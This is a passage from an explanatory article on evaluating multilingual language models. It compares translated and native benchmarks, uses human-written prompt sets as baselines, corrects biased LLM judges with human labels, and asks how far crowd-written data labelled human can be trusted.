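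Thellmann and colleagues made that comparison. They tested 29 models on MMLU questions that DeepL had translated into five Nordic and Baltic languages, about 2,800 per language. They then tested the same models on six collections originally written in those languages. One collection has separate Estonian and Lithuanian parts, so there were seven pairings. To compare the rankings, they used Kendall's tau, which in its simplest form is

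$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

*C* is the number of pairs of models that both tests rank in the same order, and *D* is the number they rank in opposite orders. The version in the study also corrects for ties. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. A tau of 0.89 means the tests rank roughly 94% of pairs in the same order, and a tau of 0.51 means about 75%.

| Native test | Language | Content | Culturally sensitive questions | Rank agreement |
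|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov | Swedish | University entrance and medical licensing exams | 14% | 0.89 |
| Exam-ET | Estonian | School exams | 45% | 0.88 |
| INCLUDE | Lithuanian | Local exams | 69% | 0.87 |
| NRK-Quiz | Norwegian | Quizzes from the public broadcaster | 86% | 0.85 |
| Danish citizenship tests | Danish | Citizenship and residence exams | 95% | 0.82 |
| INCLUDE | Estonian | Local exams | 17% | 0.72 |
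| SwedishFacts | Swedish | People and events in Sweden | 98% | 0.51 |

GPT-5.2 estimated the shares of culturally sensitive questions. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 90.6% of 500 sampled questions.

Agreement was highest where the native test covered subjects also in MMLU, such as medicine and mathematics, and lowest on facts specific to Sweden. The share of culturally sensitive questions doesn't predict agreement well by itself, since the Norwegian quizzes had a high tau and the Estonian part of INCLUDE had a fairly low one. The Estonian part has only 224 questions, so some of the disagreement may be noise.

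Tests that agree closely overall can also rank the best models differently. On Skolprov and the Lithuanian part of INCLUDE, the five best models were the same as on translated MMLU, but the native and translated top threes shared only one model, the smallest overlap possible when the top fives are identical. The leading models may be too close for tests with about 540 questions to separate. Either way, a developer can't assume that the best model on the translated test will be among the top three on the native one.

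### Does the translated score add any information?

The models in this study range from 360 million to 123 billion parameters. Almost any test of knowledge would put the largest above the smallest, so two tests can agree without having much in common. Thellmann and colleagues therefore checked whether the translated score helps to predict the native score once a model's size and command of the language are known. They fitted two regressions for each pairing:

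$$y = a + b_1 s + b_2 p + \varepsilon$$

$$y = a + b_1 s + b_2 p + b_3 x + \varepsilon$$

Here, *y* is the model's native score, *s* is the logarithm of its parameter count, *x* is its translated MMLU score, and ε is the remaining error. Language proficiency, *p*, is the model's score in the same language on Belebele, a reading-comprehension test. *R*² is the share of the variation in native scores across models that a regression accounts for. If *x* carries no new information, adding it to the regression should barely raise *R*².

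The increase is hard to compare between pairings because some start with little left to explain. The fourth column below therefore gives the share of the remaining variation that the translated score accounts for:

$$\frac{R^2_{\text{with}} - R^2_{\text{without}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{without}}}$$

| Native test | *R*² without translated score | *R*² with it | Share of remaining variation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
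| Skolprov | 0.856 | 0.984 | 89% | Robust |
| INCLUDE, Lithuanian | 0.890 | 0.965 | 69% | Robust |
| NRK-Quiz | 0.934 | 0.975 | 62% | Robust |
| Exam-ET | 0.954 | 0.979 | 53% | Robust |
| INCLUDE, Estonian | 0.818 | 0.877 | 32% | Marginal |
| Danish citizenship tests | 0.951 | 0.960 | 18% | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts | 0.353 | 0.388 | 5% | Null |

An effect counted as robust only if it was statistically significant with all 29 models included. Its estimated size also had to stay clearly above zero when the team repeatedly redrew the sample of models, and it had to remain positive and significant after the removal of any one of the 17 model families. Marginal effects were significant with all the models included but failed at least one other check. The Danish effect, for example, lost significance without the Llama, Qwen or Cohere models. The improvement for SwedishFacts was not significant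 even with all the models included (*p* = 0.24).

A null result with 29 models doesn't prove that the translated score is uninformative. The SwedishFacts result became less clear when the team added each model's English MMLU score as a control. The effect was still not significant, but the range for the estimated coefficient now lay above zero. The other six effects remained significant with this control, so the translated scores contain information that the English scores don't.

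SwedishFacts differs from the other native tests in content, and it is the only one where the model must write the answer instead of choosing from a list. Model size and Belebele scores account for only 35% of the variation in SwedishFacts scores, compared with at least 82% on every other test. Either difference could explain this drop, since Belebele is also multiple choice and has no special Swedish content. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need multiple-choice questions about Swedish facts, or open-ended questions in Swedish about general subjects.

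Thellmann and colleagues conclude that translated tests work best where their content overlaps with that of the native test. The evidence for this is suggestive, but there are only seven pairings, so one unusual test can change the overall pattern. Among the six multiple-choice tests, the relationship between local content and added information was not statistically significant. The results also come from only one translation system and five European languages.

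These studies don't show whether translated tests can detect the harm from translated training data, because they compared models that differ in size, developer and general ability. Two versions of one model, one trained on native data and the other on translated data, are the same size, and their scores often differ by only a few points. A test that reliably distinguishes a 70-billion-parameter model from a 1-billion-parameter one may not distinguish these two versions, especially if the test's wording and content resemble one of the training sets.

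### Does the score match what speakers think?

Exam scores don't show which model people prefer to use, even when the exam was written in the language. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares benchmark scores with votes from Chatbot Arena. It reports a correlation with human judgement of 0.68 for localised benchmarks and 0.47 for translated ones. The review covers 2,024 papers, but these two figures come from a smaller analysis of 30 models, in Chinese only.

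When models are ranked by their scores on the Chinese exams in CMMLU, the Spearman correlation with their Chatbot Arena ranks is 0.68. For a machine translation of MMLU, it is 0.47. Identical rankings would give a correlation of 1. The table also includes other tests from the same analysis.

| Test | Origin | Chinese | French, German, Spanish and Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMMLU | Written in Chinese | 0.68 | – |
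| MMLU | Machine-translated | 0.47 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Global MMLU | Translated, partly checked or written by people | 0.49 | 0.33 to 0.42 |
| ARC (science questions) | Machine-translated | 0.82 | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | Translated by people | 0.86 | 0.71 to 0.85 |
| XQuAD (answers in a passage) | Translated by people | 0.11 | 0.15 to 0.30 (no French result) |

Two translated tests, ARC and MGSM, matched the votes better than the Chinese exams did. The subject and kind of task therefore seem to matter more than whether the questions were first written in Chinese. Better translation made little difference, since Global MMLU's correlations were less than 0.03 above those of machine-translated MMLU in every language.

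CMMLU's lead over translated MMLU is also uncertain. With 30 models, the usual approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.43 to 0.84 for CMMLU's correlation and 0.14 to 0.71 for translated MMLU's. Because both tests used the same models, a direct test of the difference could be more precise, but Wu and colleagues don't report one. Thellmann and colleagues add that the analysis doesn't control for general model strength. A fairer comparison would match the Chinese and translated exams in subject and difficulty, and cover more than one language.

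Chatbot Arena votes are an imperfect measure of what speakers think. Wu and colleagues note that people mainly use the site for research, so its users may not represent the wider population. A knowledge exam also shouldn't predict voters' taste for long answers. In the 2024 data that Kreutzer and colleagues examined, voters declared a tie in 27% to 43% of comparisons, depending on the language.

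## How does a human-written subset serve as a baseline?

Suppose a chatbot refuses 20% of machine-translated Arabic requests but only 5% of the English originals. The chatbot may handle Arabic badly, or the translation system may have turned harmless requests into confusing or alarming ones. Testing more translated requests won't show which is true, because they would contain the same kinds of error. The developer needs Arabic requests that people wrote, and preferably also a corrected version of the translated ones.

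*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) shows how much prompts can affect scores. On a mathematics test in 11 languages, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.6% in English and 82.4% in French. Correcting the questions alone raised the French score to 90.4%, and improving only the program that extracts the final answer raised it to 91.2%. With both repairs, the model scored 98.8% in French and 99.6% in English, so the test had caused nearly all of the apparent weakness in French.

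Faults like these don't average out. A 2025 study of MMLU in Spanish, cited by Thellmann and colleagues, traced many wrong answers to ambiguous options and mistranslated technical terms. A larger translated test measures more precisely how a model handles such questions, but not what it knows.

### What the Aya Evaluation Suite can separate

For the Aya Evaluation Suite, Singh and colleagues assembled three sets of open-ended prompts:

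- **Original:** 250 prompts in each of seven languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, Portuguese, Telugu, Turkish and Yoruba), drawn at random from those that contributors wrote for the Aya Dataset.
- **Machine-translated:** 200 English prompts from Dolly, which NLLB translated into 101 languages.
- **Post-edited:** the same 200 prompts in Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian, Serbian and Spanish, after professionals corrected the translations.

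Comparing a model's behaviour on two of these sets shows the effect of whatever differs between them.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What differs | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-translated and post-edited | Language and content | Translation errors | The six post-edited ones |
| Post-edited and original | Language | Mostly content and writers | Arabic |
| Machine-translated and original | Language | Translation errors, content and writers | Six of the seven original ones |
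| English Dolly and original English | Language; no translation | Content and writers | English |

Take the chatbot that refuses 20% of the machine-translated Arabic requests. If it refuses only 6% of the post-edited ones, translation errors caused most of the refusals. If it refuses 20% of the post-edited requests but 6% of the original ones, the cause is probably something about the Dolly requests, such as their subjects. If it refuses 20% of each set, the problem is probably how the model handles Arabic.

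The fish question "Bleak or Weary", which NLLB mistranslated into Spanish, shows why both comparisons are useful. Comparing the machine-translated and post-edited versions reveals the error, but because both versions come from the same English wordplay, it can't show that the corrected question is too easy to be a useful test of Spanish.

The difference in content is partly deliberate. Reviewers chose Dolly prompts that would make sense anywhere, such as "Is art useless?", while Aya contributors wrote about their own cultures. The Telugu coordinator, for example, made sure the dataset included many Sathakams, a traditional form of poetry taught in schools. A model could answer the Dolly prompts well in fluent Telugu and still be unable to answer questions about Sathakams.

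Singh and colleagues recommend reporting results on the machine-translated set alongside those on either the post-edited or the original set. The machine-translated set covers far more languages, but a bad translation can make a model look worse than it is. The human-checked sets show how much this matters in a few languages. They provide only indirect evidence for the rest, because NLLB's errors in Spanish may be a poor guide to its errors in Wolof.

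The design also allows all three comparisons only in Arabic, the one language in both the original and the post-edited sets. Post-edited text keeps some translationese, as Toral found, so comparing it with original prompts doesn't isolate differences in content. The original prompts also come from the same contributors as the Aya training data, so a model trained on that data may do better on them simply because they are familiar.

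Kreutzer and colleagues used round-trip translation of the original prompts, which can fill part of the gap by showing the effect of translation when the content stays the same. A similar control would work for model-generated prompts. If a model rewrites people's requests in its own style without changing what they ask, comparing the rewrites with the originals can show the effect of wording, and comparing them with fully generated requests can show the effect of subject matter.

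None of these comparisons shows whether the training data caused a behaviour. To find out, a developer has to give the same prompts to two versions of a model that differ only in their training data. Including both translated and human-written prompts would show whether the version trained on translations outperforms the other only on translated prompts.

### A check that gave a different answer

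In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used human-written text to check a result from converted text. They tested 17 reward models for bias against African American Language, a variety of English spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada. No preference dataset existed for it, so they used a program to convert 1,843 non-coding RewardBench records. The program applied ten grammar rules, then respelled some words to match their pronunciation. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

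All 17 models chose the better answer less often after the conversion. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In the iPhone example, one model favoured a refusal in the mainstream version but favoured the answer that revealed the PIN in the converted one.

The team also tested whether the models gave lower scores to African American Language in general, using 2,365 human-written pairs as a check. For 2,019 of these, people rewrote African American Language tweets in mainstream English. The other 346 came from online sources and transcribed speech. The table shows the effect size, which is the average difference in score measured in standard deviations. A positive value means the model favoured mainstream English.

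| | Program-converted answers | Human-written pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Range of effect sizes | 0.44 to 1.03 | −0.65 to 0.34 |
| Models favouring mainstream English | 17 | 6 |
| Models favouring African American Language | 0 | 9 |
| Models with no significant preference | 0 | 2 |

The bias looks strong across all models when measured only on the converted text, but most models showed a slight bias in the opposite direction on the human-written pairs. A second analysis of the human-written text measured how closely each passage resembled African American Language. Closer resemblance went with lower scores in nine models and higher scores in eight.

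The check doesn't prove that the first result was an artefact. Mire and colleagues point out that the human-written pairs are mostly social media posts, not answers to requests, so they had to score the pairs with an empty prompt. Nobody knows how an empty prompt affects a reward model. Still, the conversion could plausibly explain the first result. Speakers had rated the meaning of text with the respellings at 4.69 out of 5 but its naturalness at only 3.01, so the models may have penalised awkward text rather than the dialect itself.

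The direction of the rewriting also differs. In RewardBench, the dialect version was converted from a mainstream original, while in the tweets the dialect version is the original. A mild preference for original over rewritten text would therefore push the two results in opposite directions, as observed.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need speakers of African American Language to correct the converted RewardBench answers, as the professionals did with the Dolly prompts. The human-written tweets can't be used to check the drop in accuracy either, because they don't include better and worse answers to choose between. Mire and colleagues call for a preference dataset written by speakers of the language.

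### A baseline for safety behaviour

Human-written prompts are especially important for safety, since what counts as harmful can depend on local history. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages to write prompts that might draw harmful answers from a model. The resulting Aya Red-teaming dataset has 7,419 prompts, or about 900 per language. The writers marked 66% as globally harmful, such as a question about suicide methods, and the other 34% as locally harmful, meaning that a reader needs cultural or historical knowledge to see the full harm. An example of a locally harmful prompt is a Filipino question about why the Badjao shouldn't be educated. The Badjao are an indigenous people who have been left out of the Philippine education system.

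The team tested its models on these prompts and, as a control, on a second set translated from the English prompts into the other languages. The native speakers wrote different prompts in each language, and some may have written more provocative ones than others. The share of local harms also ranges from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. If a model gives more harmful answers in French than in Arabic, the French prompts may just be harder. The translated set has the same content in every language, which makes languages easier to compare, but it contains only the harms that English speakers thought of.

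Safety training reduced harmful answers in French by 32% overall, but harmful answers to the local French prompts increased. The human-written set revealed this increase, which a test translated from English could easily have missed.

GPT-4 judged those answers, but the team suspected that it might be poorly calibrated on local harms, so native speakers also judged a sample of the answers in six languages. The table shows the percentages of answers that GPT-4 and the native speakers labeled harmful.

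| Model | GPT-4 | People | Difference | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 30.8 | 56.7 | 25.9 | 66.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11.2 | 25.6 | 14.4 | 81.8 |
| DPO alone | 22.3 | 38.3 | 16.0 | 75.3 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 14.4 | 30.5 | 16.1 | 79.7 |

Aakanksha and colleagues describe the agreement as high. GPT-4 ranked the four models in the same order as people did, but it found only about half as much harm. If GPT-4 and the people rated the same answers, GPT-4 missed roughly half of those that people called harmful in the untrained model. A developer could therefore have relied on GPT-4 to identify the safest training method, but not to measure how often the model gave harmful answers.

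### How many prompts does a comparison need?

A baseline of a few hundred prompts can detect only fairly large differences. If a model shows some behaviour at a rate *p* on *n* randomly chosen prompts, the usual 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 250 prompts and a rate of 20%, the margin is ±5 percentage points. In a comparison of two separate sets, both rates are uncertain, so the margin for the difference is √2 times as large, or about 7 points. The table gives both margins for other sizes at rates near 20%.

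| Prompts in each set | Margin for one rate | Smallest difference that stands out from chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.1 points | 15.7 points |
| 200 | 5.5 points | 7.8 points |
| 250 | 5.0 points | 7.0 points |
| 1,000 | 2.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 3,000 | 1.4 points | 2.0 points |

Even these figures are somewhat optimistic. If the true difference is exactly 7 points, a comparison of two sets of 250 will detect it only about half the time. An 80% chance of detection requires a true difference of about 10 points. Testing many languages also makes false positives more likely. With seven independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, there is a 30% chance that at least one will look significant when nothing differs.

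Rare behaviours are even harder to measure. If a model gives no harmful answers to 250 prompts, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 1.2%.

Using the same prompts in both sets considerably reduces the margin of error. Each machine-translated Aya prompt is paired with its post-edited version, so only the pairs on which the model behaves differently add uncertainty. If the model's behaviour changes on 20 of the 200 pairs, the margin of error for the difference is about 4.4 points, compared with 7.8 for two unrelated sets of 200. The original prompts have no paired versions, so the effect of content is harder to measure than the effect of translation errors.

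### Correcting a model judge with human labels

Someone also has to decide whether each answer is a refusal, say, or harmful. A model judge can label thousands of answers cheaply, but its errors may all lean the same way. People can label a random subset of the answers to measure that bias, and the developer can then subtract it:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat Y_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(Y_j-\hat Y_j\right)$$

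The first term is the average of the model's labels *Ŷ* on a large set of *N* answers. The second is the average difference between the human label *Y* and the model's label on *n* further answers. Each label is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

Suppose a judge labels 10,000 answers and calls 30% of them refusals. On another 500 answers, the judge finds 155 refusals (31%) and people find 110 (22%). The judge's rate on those 500 is 9 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 30 − 9 = 21%.

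The margin depends on how often the judge and people disagree, not just on the net difference. Say they disagree on 75 of the 500 answers. The judge alone called 60 of these refusals, and people alone called the other 15 refusals, which gives the net difference of 45. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{0.30\times0.70}{10{,}000}+\frac{0.15-0.09^2}{500}\approx 0.000021+0.000284,$$

where 0.15 is the disagreement rate. The margin is therefore 1.96 × √0.000305, or 3.4 points. The 500 human labels alone would give 22% with a margin of 3.6 points, so 10,000 model labels have added about as much precision as 60 more human labels would. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 doubly labelled answers, and labelling a million more with the judge would hardly change it.

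The large set is much more useful when the judge and the human labels disagree less often. With 25 disagreements instead of 75, the margin would fall to about 2.1 points, which would take nearly 1,500 human labels to reach without the judge. With more than about 85 disagreements and the same net difference, the corrected estimate would be less precise than one based on the human labels alone.

This method is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), which gives valid confidence intervals without assumptions about how the model makes its predictions. *PPI++* (2023) improves on it by choosing how much weight λ to give the judge's labels. The estimate becomes the human average plus λ times the judge's rate on the large set minus its rate on the small set, with the subtraction done first. Setting λ to 0 gives the human average alone, and setting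 it to 1 gives the formula above.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare these methods with an older correction from epidemiology, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It uses the judge's sensitivity *q*₁ (the share of true refusals it detects) and specificity *q*₀ (the share of other answers it correctly leaves unflagged):

$$\hat\theta_{\text{RG}}=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

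*p̂* is the judge's rate on the large set. In the example, *q*₁ is 95/110 and *q*₀ is 330/390. The table shows each method applied to the same numbers.

| Method | Estimated refusal rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 model labels, uncorrected | 30.0% | 0.9 points, ignoring bias |
| 500 human labels alone | 22.0% | 3.6 points |
| Simple correction | 21.0% | 3.4 points |
| Weighted correction (λ = 0.54) | 21.5% | 2.8 points |
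| Rogan–Gladen | 20.6% | 4.6 points |

The uncorrected estimate has the smallest margin of error but is the furthest from what people found. Weighting makes the large set worth about 300 extra human labels instead of 60, so a developer with a mediocre judge should use weighting. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than the one from the human labels alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the simple correction always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen.

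Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller. This limit matters most for the newest models, since there may be no better model available to judge them.

Human writing can also make the judge more accurate. *HREF* (2024) gave model judges a reference answer to use when comparing two others. Every judge agreed with people more often when the reference was written by a person than when it was written by GPT-4-Turbo. Automatic measures of similarity, such as ROUGE, agreed with people more often when the reference was model-written. Model-written answers resemble one another, so a model-written reference suits a measure based only on resemblance.

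### When the correction goes wrong

The doubly labelled answers must be a random sample of the answers that the developer wants to measure. Suppose half of the 10,000 answers are in Spanish and half in Telugu, and the judge's rate is 2 points too high in Spanish and 16 points too high in Telugu. The average bias is 9 points, as before. If the developer can find only Spanish-speaking annotators, the correction subtracts 2 points and gives 28% instead of 21%. The calculated margin does not reflect this error. It is safer to take a random sample in each language and correct each language's rate separately.

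The same problem can create a false difference between translated and human-written prompts. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20% of both sets. On the translated prompts, the judge detects 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. On the human-written prompts, which include more local harms, it detects only 60% and wrongly flags 5%. The measured rates are then 26% for the translated set and 16% for the human-written one. Subtracting the translated set's 6-point overestimate from both rates would leave the false 10-point gap, so each set needs its own human labels to correct for the judge's errors.

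*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines this problem in comparisons between models. It measures a judge's quality by *J*, the judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, so a perfect judge scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. When the same correction is applied to two models, any difference in how well the judge handles their answers causes an error in the comparison. The correction divides by *J*, so a small *J* enlarges that error. In one simulation, *J* was 0.3 for one model's answers and 0.6 for the other's, and the shared Rogan–Gladen correction gave a worse comparison than the judge's raw labels.

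This also happened with real data. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, its *J* was 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for Qwen2.5 7B. A comparison using a shared correction gave a confident result in favour of the less accurate model. Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model before sharing a correction, which uses some of the human labels that sharing was meant to save.

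The figures from Aakanksha and colleagues show the same danger. GPT-4 underestimated the rate of harmful answers by 25.9 percentage points before safety training but by only 14.4 after supervised fine-tuning. Adding the first figure to GPT-4's rate for the fine-tuned model would give 37.1%, above the 25.6% that people found. The drop in harmful answers would then appear to be 19.6 points instead of 31.1, understating the benefit of training by more than a third.

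Collecting more comparisons from an LLM judge doesn't remove the need for human labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that such comparisons alone can't separate an answer's quality from the judge's preference for certain presentation styles, much as votes alone can't show whether annotators overvalue length. Any method that claims to separate them relies on an assumption, which developers can test for a particular judge and task with a few trusted labels. Developers can also present the same content in two forms, so that a difference in the judge's choices can only come from the presentation.

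### Using the correction in training

The same idea can correct preference training as well as measurement. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, adapt DPO to a large dataset with model-generated preference labels and a small one with human labels. Their corrected loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\hat Z_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}w_j\left[\ell(\hat Z_j)-\ell(Z_j)\right].$$

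Here ℓ is the DPO loss on one pair of answers, *Ẑ* is the model's choice between them, and *Z* is the human choice. The first term is the ordinary training loss on the model's labels. The second subtracts an estimate of how much those labels distort the loss. Xia and colleagues note that this method is closely related to prediction-powered inference. Their bound on the remaining error includes a term proportional to √(ν/*n*), where ν is the rate at which the model and people disagree and *n* is the number of human labels. If the disagreement rate falls to a quarter of its original value, a quarter as many human labels will keep that term the same.

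The weight *w* is the main addition. The human-labelled answers may come from a different model than the rest, for instance when a developer reuses an older public dataset. In that case, *w* gives more influence to pairs typical of the large dataset. If both answers in a pair are twice as likely under the model that wrote the large dataset as under the model that wrote the labelled answers, the pair gets a weight of four.

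To test the method, the team took datasets with trusted labels, flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate a poor judge, and restored the correct labels on a random 20% of the pairs. The table shows the results for a small model trained to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A continuation wins if a separate classifier rates it more positive than the one the model produced before preference training.

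| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO on the mixed labels | 83.9% |
| Corrected DPO on the same labels | 93.3% |
| Ordinary DPO with every label correct | 96.1% |

The correction recovered most of the loss. It also beat ordinary DPO on summaries. The trusted labels came from people in the summary test and from GPT-4o mini in the film-review test.

The experiment is an easy and incomplete test of the method. Random flips make a judge unreliable, but they don't make it favor long answers, flattery or the writing of its own student models, which are the biases the method is meant to remove. Both parts of each dataset also contained answers from the same source, so there was no difference in source for the weights to correct.

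The most important missing comparison is ordinary DPO trained on only the correctly labelled 20%. When the simple correction is used to estimate a rate near 50%, adding a judge that disagrees with people 40% of the time gives a less precise result than using the human labels alone. Training is more complicated than estimating a rate, but without this comparison it isn't clear that the model-generated labels helped at all.

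The weights also adjust only for differences in the answers, not in the prompts. A developer with human labels for Dolly prompts but only model labels for prompts written by Yoruba speakers still could not measure the judge's bias on the second set. Correcting the labels on translated prompts also cannot show how a model would respond to prompts that Yoruba speakers wrote.

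## How far can data labelled human-written be trusted?

The comparisons in the previous section treat a human-written set as a sample of what speakers of a language write. But a few people may have written most of it, or the project's rules may have given it an unusual style. Some of the writers may also have pasted in text from a chatbot.

### How many people wrote it?

Although 2,997 people registered for the Aya project, at least half of the dataset's languages had 15 or fewer contributors. In 12 languages, five or fewer people supplied every example. Zulu and Sindhi each had only one contributor. A baseline in these languages may reflect a few people's habits. Singh and colleagues warn that French examples might cover the history and food of France but include little about Québec, Togo or Senegal.

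The volunteers were also unlike the general population. About 68.1% of registered users were men, and more than two-thirds were aged 18 to 35. Of the 130 people who contributed in English, 95 wrote it as a second language. *Aya Model* describes the pairs as "written by native speakers", but the project required only fluency. Some of the English baseline therefore tests how models handle second-language English, though the number of contributors doesn't show how many of the pairs do so.

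Having few writers also makes a baseline less precise than its size suggests. Suppose each writer supplies *m* of the *n* prompts, and a model's behaviour on two prompts by the same writer has a correlation of ρ. The set then gives only as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

prompts by different people. The table applies this standard formula to 250 prompts and a behaviour with a rate near 20%, using an illustrative correlation of 0.1.

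| Writers | Prompts by each | Equivalent number of independent prompts | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 2 | 227 | 5.2 points |
| 25 | 10 | 132 | 6.8 points |
| 5 | 50 | 42 | 12.0 points |
| 1 | 250 | 10 | about 25 points |

More prompts from the same person would barely help. With a single writer, nobody can estimate the correlation, because there is no other writer to compare.

The Aya test prompts avoid the worst cases. Their seven languages each had at least 2,000 original pairs, and the English and Portuguese pairs were among the most evenly spread across contributors. But the only writing available for a Zulu baseline comes from one person.

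### How do instructions and rewards shape the text?

The Aya guidelines urged contributors to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Edits made answers 25% longer on average, and answers also grew longer after the organisers introduced the Aya Score, a quality score based on peer ratings. Contributors unsure how formal to be were told to imagine the voice they would expect from a language model. Some human-written answers may therefore imitate a chatbot.

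Answer lengths also differ greatly between languages. Japanese answers are on average 31% shorter than their requests, while Yoruba answers are about 26 times as long as theirs. A developer who used these answers to judge whether a model is too wordy would apply very different standards in the two languages.

The project also rewarded volume, with certificates and clothing at 500, 1,000 and 5,000 contributions. One person made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Arabic but misunderstood the format. They used a passage of text as the request and its continuation as the answer, with no instruction to continue it. A person submitted these items, but they are a poor guide to what people ask a chatbot.

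Original Aya pairs had an approval rate of 81%, compared with 50% for xP3. This is only limited reassurance, because the raters were fellow volunteers who had seen the same guidelines as the writers. Approval also rose with length (correlation 0.27). The ratings show that volunteers liked the kind of text the project encouraged, but other speakers might not.

### How often do crowd workers use a model?

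Many projects pay crowd workers to write text, but the workers can use a chatbot to do it. In an early study of this problem, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) to summarise medical abstracts. They used keystroke records and a text classifier to estimate how many summaries involved a model. In a follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), they cut the estimated rate by about half by asking workers not to use models and making it harder to do so.

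Two newer studies measured the problem in other ways. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed people about drones on MTurk and on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers, and flagged those who repeatedly pasted in outside text or admitted using a model. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched the histories with the workers' 712,930 submissions.

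| Study | Period | Work | Share with model help |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* | 2023 | Summaries, MTurk | 33–46% |
| *Prevalence and prevention* | 2023 | Summaries, no restrictions | About 30% |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Survey, MTurk | 83.7% |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Survey, Prolific | 8% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | December 2022–February 2026 | All eligible tasks, Prolific | 1.0% |

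The 1% figure is the most direct measurement, but it is an average over more than 127,000 studies of many kinds, with no separate rate for writing tasks. Workers were more likely to use ChatGPT on longer and better-paid tasks, so the rate could be higher for writing instruction data. The figure also leaves out other chatbots, which 76.5% of these workers used more than once a month.

Xu and Malkin's results are less certain because they could not confirm who had used a model. Their 8% is four people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 19%. The gap between the platforms is far too large to be chance. About 41% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, which may indicate coordinated accounts.

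In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 21 of the 408 workers accounted for 64% of the submissions with model help. If one of the few writers in a small language relies on a model this often, much of that language's "human" data could come from a model.

Prohibiting AI or asking workers whether they used it doesn't reliably keep model-written text out of data labelled human-written. Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of the submissions with model help, including all 60 for which the visible instructions prohibited AI. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, only 11% of those asked directly said they had ever used AI on a study, while 68% of the 408 observed workers had done so. The observed workers all used ChatGPT regularly, but so did 63% of those surveyed, so some respondents probably didn't admit to using AI on studies.

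Technical barriers also have drawbacks. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on MTurk, at least 27.5% of participants still appeared to use a model, and 29.4% gave poor answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.

The effect on a baseline is easy to estimate in a simple case. If a share *c* of the supposedly human set comes from a model, and that part behaves just like the model-generated set, the measured difference between the two sets is

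$$D_{\text{measured}} = (1-c)\,D_{\text{true}}.$$

A true difference of 10 points would shrink to 9.9 points at the 1% rate, but to 1.6 points at the MTurk rate. Sehgal and colleagues cite one simulation in which model use weakened an effect, but another in which it inflated a result.

### Can detectors find the model-written text?

Detection of model-written text now works very well on long English documents. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested both language models and trained detectors on 36,427 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of fully model-written texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 documents trusted to be human-written, and Pangram flagged none. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram's developer.

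These results may not carry over to instruction data. The documents averaged 751 words, while a request such as "Who wrote the book *La Sagouine*?" has six. The false-alarm figures also exclude text in other languages, partly because the team suspected some of it was machine-translated.

Mixed authorship is also harder to detect. In a smaller sample, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, recognised model-written prose in 96.5% of fully generated texts but only 81.2% of those where a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the wording. Trying to catch partial use as well can lead to more false accusations. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero's false alarms rose about tenfold when the researchers counted its "mixed" label as AI use and accepted less confident verdicts.

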